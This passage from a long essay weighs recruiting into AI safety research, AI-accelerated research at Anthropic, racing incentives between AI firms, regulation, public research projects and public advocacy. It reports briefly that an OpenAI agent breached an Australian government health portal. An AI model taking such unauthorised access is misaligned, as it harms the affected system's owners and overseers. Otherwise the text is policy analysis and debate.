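If the right answer is 10 and two like-minded experts both guess 7, their average is wrong by 3. Two people who disagree might guess 6 and 12. Their individual squared errors are slightly larger on average, 10 instead of 9, but their average guess is 9, which is wrong by only 1. Choosing a research agenda is not much like averaging guesses, so the theorem supports recruiting outsiders only loosely. It does suggest looking for people who disagree with current researchers, such as an economist or a cryptographer, because they add more variance than a newcomer who has taken the same courses under the same mentors as everyone else.

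### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more useful and so encourages companies to build more of it. InstructGPT is the standard example. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak says that safety and alignment are themselves capabilities, because people will not use an unreliable system for anything important. Even measuring progress can help competitors. When the evaluator METR assessed Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed details that it said "could accelerate other AI developers" from the published report.

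The value of a piece of work depends on how much it contributes to safety and how much to capabilities. A result that brings dangerous systems forward by one month but saves three months of safety research is worth having. Nobody can measure these effects reliably, but alignment is a far smaller field than capabilities research, and a typical recruit is unlikely to change the pace of capabilities research. The exceptions are recruits who develop methods that every company will want. This is a reason to steer recruits towards testing, oversight and detecting deception, and away from work that a product team would do anyway.

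One reader of Aschenbrenner's essay had a different fear, that the mere existence of alignment research reassures people. Companies keep developing AI in the hope that somebody will solve the problem, and politicians assume that clever people are handling it. A field with ten times as many researchers would reassure them more, whether or not it had found anything. This danger seems real, but it calls for researchers to be frank about what they cannot do, because a small field whose members overstate their results would be just as misleading.

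### Field-builders who recruit field-builders

Bringing two equally good people into the field seems to accomplish more than working alone, but if the recruits reason the same way, they will also recruit instead of doing research, and nobody will do any.

Whether recruiting pays depends on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher has *T* years before dangerous systems arrive. She can do research throughout and contribute *T* person-years. Or she can spend one year finding two recruits, who train for another year, after which all three do research until the deadline. That comes to

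(*T* − 1) + 2(*T* − 2) = 3*T* − 5

person-years. With five years left, recruiting yields ten person-years instead of five. With two years left it yields one instead of two. The two choices are equal at two and a half years, or later if some of the recruits would have joined without her. If the recruits go on to recruit others before doing any research, each extra round needs another two years, and a long enough chain produces nothing before the deadline.

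Recruitment can also harm the recruits. One field-builder who turned to research describes people who finished an introductory course believing that a few more would make them safety researchers, but then couldn't get into the competitive programmes. Some gave up on the field. He thinks anyone who designs such courses should first spend time doing research, because otherwise other people suffer for the designer's mistakes. This would slow recruitment in the short run, but it would probably improve the advice newcomers get. Field-builders would still be needed, since employers told MATS Research that they increasingly need people who manage projects and explain technical work to governments.

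### A few exceptional people

If alignment needs one great idea from someone like Newton, hundreds of competent researchers might never find it. MATS Research makes a related distinction between "Iterators", who run experiments quickly within an established line of research, and "Connectors", who invent new lines of research. At the end of 2025, employers mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years.

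Recruiting widely is one way to find exceptional people, because nobody can identify them in advance. If one recruit in a thousand has the necessary talent, a field of 1,100 has a 67% chance of containing at least one such person, and a field of 2,200 has an 89% chance. This assumes that the second 1,100 are as promising as the first, which may be wrong because people with an unusual gift for the subject are likely to have found it already. That objection applies more to training more people of the same age and background than to approaching accomplished scientists who have never considered alignment.

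Barak doubts that a single insight will solve alignment. He compares AI safety to computer security, which depends on many imperfect layers and on the dull work of getting people to use them. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method of checking that data is unaltered. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. If alignment is similar, it needs many competent people as well as a few brilliant ones.

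### When AI does the research

All these arguments assume that people do the work. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which is relevant to how much time is available and how useful more researchers would be. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining employee surveys and data on computing, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

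The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she estimated how much faster the researchers must have become. An AI system's capability depends on the methods and the amount of computing used to train it. If computing grows at its usual rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find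 as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

Cotra compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched it by hiring any number of people, because a team of ten does not do ten times as much useful work as one person. On the logarithmic model, a tenfold increase in labour equals 3.3 doublings, while hiring another 1,100 safety researchers equals one at best. If AI helps safety researchers as much as it helps Anthropic's engineers, giving the existing researchers the best models and enough computing power could therefore do more for safety than doubling their number.

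### Whether recruits would come too late

Based on METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

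If Lifland and colleagues are right, most recruitment is too late. Someone who starts a twelve-week fellowship in January 2027 and follows it with a one-year residency will finish in the spring of 2028. A new doctoral student will take years longer. By the calculation above, a researcher with one year left should not spend it recruiting. Lifland and colleagues therefore put their hopes in an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, not in a larger field.

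However, their forecast is not independent of METR's assessment, which was their biggest single reason for the change. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors. In August, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as they now believe it has. Since the model was so wrong then, the November forecast could be wrong in the other direction.

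Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but treats whether progress will then keep accelerating as a separate question. The doubling of speed rules out the view that limited computing power would prevent extra labour from greatly accelerating progress. Computing power could still become the limit later, or many improvements might only work in ever larger models. In either case, there could be years between the automation of research and superintelligence, during which people would still have work to do.

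People can keep recruiting without rejecting forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon. Someone who gives those forecasts even odds should discount by about half the value of a recruit who needs years of training, because the recruit will still be useful if the forecasts are wrong. They should hardly discount the value of an experienced engineer who can contribute within a few months.

### Whether AI makes people more valuable

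The opposite view is that automation increases the need for people who can direct and check AI systems. METR's tests give this view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems keep getting better at coding and other work where a computer can check the result, but remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs similar abilities, especially to decide whether to trust a safety method that an AI system has proposed.

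The weakness may be temporary. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) states that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly "and are getting harder to measure". A newcomer who trains for two years to do what models could not do in November 2026 risks finding that models can do it by the end of the training.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses how AI and people combine, which affects how much each recruit adds. Suppose AI makes each of 1,100 researchers ten times as productive. Doubling the number of people then doubles the total, from the equivalent of 11,000 researchers to 22,000. Suppose instead that AI systems work by themselves and add the equivalent of 9,900 researchers. Another 1,100 people then raise the total from 11,000 to only 12,100, or 0.14 of a doubling. The case for recruiting is therefore weak unless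 people have to steer the AI systems.

A participant in that discussion suggested that current safety research might matter more as training for the researchers than for its results. Another largely agreed, calling language models a "competence multiplier" and adding that some people's competence is negative. MATS Research heard about an example of this among engineers. Experienced engineers notice and correct bad design in AI-written code, while junior ones often accept it and somebody later has to rewrite the code. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose a research direction and check what AI produces.

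This makes automation a better argument for recruiting experienced scientists and engineers than for enlarging the fellowships. But people acquire judgement by doing the junior work that AI is taking over. Employers who stop training beginners in 2027 will therefore lack senior researchers in the 2030s, unless the forecasts of short timelines are right and the field no longer exists in its present form by then.

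Barak thinks it would be a mistake to leave alignment to an automated scientist. He expects no clear interval between the first AI that can do expert research and the widespread use of powerful AI, so there would be no convenient moment to ask it for a solution. A good idea also needs systems that can put it into practice. An AI that finds a flaw in a program is of little help if the program's makers cannot send out a secure update. People can collect data, build tests and set up monitoring now, and a late discovery would be useless without that work.

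More time would help recruits under almost any of these assumptions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from the end of November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and introducing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had joined its call for a slower pace without giving details. Two weeks is too short to train anybody, but a year's delay would let many experienced people change fields. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of a think tank argues that governments' willingness to act is now scarcer than research, but he defends research as the way people keep finding dangers they had not thought of. He admits that his own organisation does this kind of work.

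## The case for state and public involvement

The three main arguments for giving governments a large part in AI safety are that competing companies take too much risk, that only a state can make every developer disclose information or obey a rule, and that some research needs public money. The case for involving the public is separate, and someone could accept either case without the other. People may have a right to help choose the values and risks that AI companies impose on them, and governments may not act until voters care.

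### Two companies and a shared danger

Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, because a company that pays for it cannot keep the benefit to itself. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) imagined a company that could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is about 8,000 expected deaths, and almost none of the people at risk would share the profit. He thought the temptation to deploy would be greatest with partly aligned systems. A company can earn a lot from a system that is useful but not trustworthy, while nobody wants to deploy a useless one.

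Competition makes this worse. Suppose two firms share a market worth 100, and each can develop its system carefully or fast. If both choose the same pace, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. Each firm that goes fast also adds a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. On average, the firms then earn:

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
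| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 27, B 63 |
| **A goes fast** | A 63, B 27 | A 40, B 40 |

Whatever B does, A earns 13 more by going fast, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 50 if both had been careful. If A then slows down alone, it loses 13, B gains 23, and the risk falls only from 20% to 10%.

A government can change this with a penalty of more than 13 for going fast. Both firms are then careful, nobody pays the penalty, and each earns 50. Even a selfish company therefore has reason to ask for rules that bind it and its rivals. The firms could also agree to split all revenue equally, so that going fast alone would bring in only 45. But agreements between rivals to share revenue or hold back products may conflict with competition law, so the firms might need a government's permission.

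The table omits losses to people outside the two firms. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 to the rest of the world, each fast firm imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders, equal to the value of the whole market. A monopoly that owned both firms would have no rival to race, but it would still ignore this loss. It would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for any revenue increase of more than about 11%.

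The result also depends on the size of the danger. If each fast firm added more than a 29% chance of catastrophe, each would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in a model where two companies can change speed at any time and the danger begins when AI gets ahead of safety. The companies race if the danger is low and hold back without government intervention if it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Holding back is harder when a company can hide its latest systems, because it can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in this middle range, compulsory disclosure might achieve much of what a speed limit would.

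Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three companies. The companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into making AI more capable extends this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting its speed, cuts the chance only to 54%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the model shows what a common rule could achieve if the danger is that high, but does not provide evidence that it is.

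People also behave somewhat like the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a game in which participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind, and reacted to their opponent's previous choice. A company board may behave differently because it has far more at stake than a player in an experiment, but it also has more to lose by falling behind.

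Competition can also increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled one provider of a language model and several firms that build products on it. Competition generally led those firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's total profit. The provider could still invest too little, because it did not receive the full value of making its model safer. Tsoy's examples of harm include toxic answers and misinformation. Customers can punish a product for those, but any protection a chatbot offered against extinction would also cover people who had not bought it.

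### Disclosure, binding rules and public research

Several companies have adopted similar voluntary safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that such measures work over the long term, and noted that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in 2026 has the same weakness. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much as before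 from speeding up.

Dario Amodei has become one of the strongest advocates of binding rules from inside the industry. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the commercial race makes it increasingly hard to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aeroplanes, which regulators can ground. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

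The power to require disclosure is more modest, but companies have shown why a government may need it. METR could publish its assessment of Anthropic's research only after Anthropic had removed much of the best evidence. The European Union already requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. Yet *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear, and a state can compel companies to disclose only what its law defines.

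The argument for public research money is weaker than it was in 2012, when few others would fund the work. Private donors expected to give far more in 2026 than the British Alignment Project has to spend. But some work still needs state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need their own government's help to protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would need ways to check a model's safety without learning its secrets, and companies have little reason to pay for those. Public research might also make restraint easier, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model companies hold back under a wider range of conditions when safety advances faster.

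### Objections to state control

The most common objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve private interests instead of public ones. In the classic version, big companies welcome strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. AI seems especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms control most of the resources. People qualified to regulate AI have often worked for the companies or could later.

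For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups in early 2024. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, and were less worried about rules that shut out competitors. In 15 of 17 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems politicians discuss, as a way the industry gets what it wants. Most did not think that companies had already captured American policy.

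Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, take a darker view. They list 27 ways industry can influence regulation in its favour, often with a government's help, and found 249 examples in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. Their study does not measure how much capture occurs, and some of what they count, such as breaking copyright law, is misconduct that a regulator could be trying to stop. But they and Wei's experts make the same point against people who cite capture as a reason not to regulate, which is that leaving companies alone gives them what they want if they prefer weak rules.

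One proposed remedy is to let several private regulators, licensed by the government, compete to supervise companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that companies would find it harder to capture many regulators than one, but does not claim to have solved the problem. Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Another remedy is to separate testing from enforcement. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that safety institutes can work closely with companies if other agencies have the power to punish them. In Britain and the United States, however, no agency has such powers over advanced models in general.

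A second objection is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central government regulator is ill-suited to governing AI and would cut short political arguments that society needs to have. Amodei grants that 2023 and 2024 were too early for detailed rules, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. He supported laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures so that officials could learn before they had to decide, which answers critics who fear pointless rules.

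Krueger has a different complaint about ignorance, which applies to Amodei's plan. In Mattila's 2026 interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he says he left the British AI Safety Institute partly because testing methods are immature and give "false assurances". A government licence based on poor tests could make a dangerous model look safe. Better tests would help, but until they exist a regulator should be able to refuse a licence when the evidence is inconclusive, as well as when a test reveals a danger.

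States could also turn a commercial race into a military one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The strongest argument for such a program is the same table with countries in place of firms, since neither can risk slowing down alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for caution, that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates think, and that one country's race makes its opponent more likely to race. If two governments believed the danger was high enough, each would have a selfish reason to hold back, just as the two firms would. But both would have to believe it, and each would want to check that the other had stopped.

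Politicisation is a danger even without a foreign rival. Leicht complains in *Failing the Future* that opponents of AI safety in Washington spend their time on the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic and on defeating mild state laws. A president who could block any model might use that power against a company he disliked. Amodei therefore wants the law to limit the power to the four dangers Amodei identifies, require evidence from outside testers, and guard against favouritism. The danger exists even without a new law, since the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 without an AI statute. A narrow law could give officials less discretion than they have now.

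The objection about liberty has the most far-reaching consequences. *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms* (Togelius, 2023) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Bombs require rare uranium and expensive enrichment plants, and people do not need them in daily life, whereas billions of people use computers that can train some kind of AI. Togelius, a computer scientist, argues that if a law restricted models above a certain size, researchers would switch to many small models working together, or to methods nobody has yet thought of. He concludes that effective control would mean monitoring what people compute on their own devices. He thinks that would be a nightmare and favours regulating only products, such as credit-scoring software.

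Krueger accepts part of this. He told Mattila that requiring people to stay in charge of all important AI decisions would need "unprecedented levels of surveillance". He would instead eliminate the giant data centres, recent AI chips and the most advanced chip factories, and leave consumer devices alone. The most capable models still need enormous facilities, which makes this more practical. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, estimated that a public laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies in 2026. Inspectors could find sites of that size without searching people's laptops. But Togelius's objection will become stronger if researchers learn to get the same results from much less computing, so controlling hardware is a temporary solution.

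### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

Several writers want governments to run a very large research project as well as regulate AI. Their models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, and CERN, the European laboratory where scientists from many countries share particle accelerators and publish their findings. Plans that invoke the same model now differ widely. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the CERN comparison to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

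| Proposal | Aim | What it would centralise |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Project | find out how to build safe AI | the best researchers, with money from several governments |
| AI Safety Project | make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse | safety experts, computing power and access to companies' models |
| European CERN for AI | build trustworthy general-purpose AI | chips, engineers and basic research |
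| MAGIC | prevent extinction | all research on the most advanced AI |
| American commission's plan | reach AGI before China | one country's effort to build AGI |

The San Francisco Project, described in Salon (2023), would work on AI safety with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. The same month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) made a similar appeal, noting that in two years forecasters had moved their estimate for the arrival of weak AGI from about 2040 to 2026. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the clearest account of how such a project might work. Companies would agree to give its researchers access to their models, and the project would bring together computing power, engineers and leading experts from inside and outside the industry.

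A project of this kind would leave companies free to race. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that it might also spread knowledge with dangerous uses and lead companies to do less safety research of their own because someone else was paying for it. To limit these risks, it suggests giving company researchers joint appointments and restricting membership.

The European plan would produce its own advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a publicly funded project would have different incentives from a company's, and that countries could share the cost of a large computing centre. In Gan's model, however, another competitor raises the total risk. A public laboratory would avoid this only if it did not try to win, but the Centre for Future Generations wants one that can compete with the leading companies.

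*Taking control* (2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal, a single international institution called MAGIC with the exclusive right to do research on the most advanced AI. A treaty would cap the computing power that anyone else could use. This would end the race in the two-firm example by leaving only one developer, but it would also create the greatest concentration of power. Amodei warns that a state with powerful AI could put it in charge of a drone army that obeys unlawful orders, or use it to watch every citizen. An institution run by many countries might resist such abuses better than a national one, but only if no single government controlled its computers.

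Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, regards the Manhattan Project as a warning about secrecy and national rivalry rather than a model. CERN is a more attractive comparison, but no company wanted to build colliders, so CERN never had to stop any from doing so. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports a CERN for AI but admits that its biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. Demis Hassabis is at least open to the idea in principle. At Davos in January 2026, he said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

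For now, the projects that seem most feasible would do the least to slow the race between companies, because they require companies to give up very little. Their value depends on whether the main problem is a lack of knowledge about safety or a lack of enforcement. A shared laboratory could help with the first, but companies that already know how to be safer and would fall behind if they took the time need a rule that applies to all of them.

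### Letting the public choose values and risks

In the two-firm example, people outside the companies face an expected loss of 200 when both firms race, but they have no say in the decision. Their lack of a say is the basis of the argument from legitimacy, which would apply even if politicians were eager to act and experts agreed on every technical question. Technical knowledge cannot determine how much risk people should bear for other people's profit or whose values a chatbot should follow.

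AI companies have experimented with public input mainly on values. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 short statements and cast 38,252 votes through Polis, an online tool on which people vote on one another's statements. The organisers selected statements with broad support across the opinion groups that Polis identified, and rewrote them as a "constitution" for training a model. They then compared that model with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic's staff.

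The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on access for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. The models had similar political leanings and performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who used them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test of stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, which included age, disability and religion.

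The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less useful, but not how to settle a serious disagreement. Participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and the organisers left out both sides' statements because neither had broad enough support. Staff also decided which statements to remove as duplicates and how to word the principles. The participants were all Americans, although people all over the world use Anthropic's models.

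In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic methods for setting AI's rules. Two years later it asked more than 1,000 people from a range of countries to judge possible answers from its models, and compared their judgements with its own written rules. The judgements mostly agreed with the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes and rejected or postponed others. The company kept the final decision, so this was a consultation.

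None of these experiments asked participants whether the company should build its next model, or what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. Those questions bear more directly on the founding circle's concern, and companies have more to lose by asking them. Juries and citizens' assemblies hear from experts before they decide, which is one reply to the common objection that most people do not know enough about AI to answer. Another is that a population can choose how much risk to accept even if specialists have to estimate it. The harder problem is that specialists disagree widely about how large the risk is.

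### Quiet influence or a mass movement

The argument from leverage is that politicians may act only when voters care, because governments have many other problems and AI companies can afford lobbyists. For years, most of the founding circle did not try to make voters care. They ran a public conference until 2012, but mainly to find supporters and recruits. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they thought a few clever people with enough money could solve the problem. They also feared that publicity would start the race they wanted to prevent. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

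By 2023 keeping quiet could no longer prevent a race, because ChatGPT had publicly started one. Quiet influence had also achieved less than its supporters hoped. Krueger said the limits on his public outreach were one of his main reasons for leaving the British institute. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by September Sanders had proposed a law to bar AI models that exceed human capabilities. In October *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, announced Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

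Anton Leicht is one of the best-known opponents of a mass movement. He told Transformer that the safety community's main assets are respected experts and vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. To attract enough people, he argued, it would have to take up causes such as child safety and data centres, and politicians might then pass laws on those subjects and drop the risk of extinction. His argument has some support from a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

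Transformer draws the opposite conclusion from the same poll, that campaigners on extinction risk may need to join a coalition with other causes to get the issue on the agenda at all. Alex McCoy, who organises left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, also wants safety advocates to ally themselves with other groups. He argues that Congress will pass AI laws whether or not they take part, and that organised groups will decide what those laws contain. The opposition is already organised, and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, wants to start with people's worries about their children or a nearby data centre and then lead them to the larger danger.

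The dispute over data centres shows the possible drawbacks of such a coalition. Holly Buck, quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, argues that stopping their construction would only change where companies develop AI and who can use it. Aaron Regunberg replies that a moratorium is "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control, not the goal itself. Buck is right that one country's moratorium would not slow its rivals. But campaigners could use companies' need for electricity and local permission to demand rules that apply everywhere. Leicht asks whether they would remember to make that demand.

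Stop the AI Race's demand for a conditional pause is much narrower, and it fits the two-firm example well. A firm that makes the promise risks nothing, because it slows down only when its rival does, and both then earn 50 instead of 40. But someone has to check whether the rival has slowed down, which is difficult. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) says he joined the July march because he admired this demand, and that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general. The march still drew only hundreds of people, which is the weakness McCoy would expect.

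Alarming people can also lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Earlier, the Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings emerged of him saying that the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words. Transformer argues that decades of climate campaigning did not lead to a wave of attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. That is plausible, but campaigners who tell people that a few named executives may kill everyone have a particular duty to rule out violence.

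McCoy has the better argument about whether to seek public support, because experts had good access to politicians in 2023 and much of what they gained disappeared when governments changed their priorities. On what to ask for, Leicht is more persuasive, since public anger alone would be as likely to produce a ban on data centres in one state as a rule on dangerous models. A movement with one precise demand avoids some of Leicht's objections, though so far it has attracted fewer people than the broad coalition McCoy wants.

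### Whether fear of extinction serves the industry

Some critics think that both regulators and campaigners have fallen for a story that benefits AI companies. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its staff as geniuses whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand. In this account, warnings of doom work as advertising, and journalists ask how likely extinction is but seldom ask why company researchers should be the authorities on it.

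Wiener and Good described the danger decades before these companies existed, so the industry did not invent the fear, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom and Hawking. The warnings are also odd advertising, since the companies' opponents now quote them in court and the companies' heads worry about a movement to ban AI. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune (2026). The engineer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the staff letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he believes everyone he knows who signed it was sincere.

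A subtler version of the criticism applies even if safety advocates are sincere. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, Baptists for moral reasons and bootleggers because they sold alcohol illegally. In this comparison, safety advocates are the Baptists, and their support can help large companies obtain rules that keep out competitors. Axios reported that OpenAI helped shape the language of the staff letter, which gives critics a reason to examine whom its proposals would benefit.

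The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes the criticism from the left, arguing that governments' interest in extinction risk brought them closer to the industry and that most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary. The second point fits the American and British institutes better than the European Union, where developers have legal duties. The daily newsletter The AI Daily Brief noted another complaint, that companies were asking Washington to stop work they could in theory stop themselves. The two-firm example explains why a company might hesitate to stop alone, but not why it would refuse to promise to pause if its rivals did too.

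The companies' motives and profits don't show whether the danger is real, since a company can gain from a true warning. But they do give legislators a reason to examine what each company would lose under the rules it supports. Compulsory testing above a high computing threshold would fall mainly on the largest developers, although they could also afford it most easily. A universal limit on the pace of AI development would deny the leading company the chance to extend its lead, and a company that supported such a limit would be harder to accuse of seeking an advantage.
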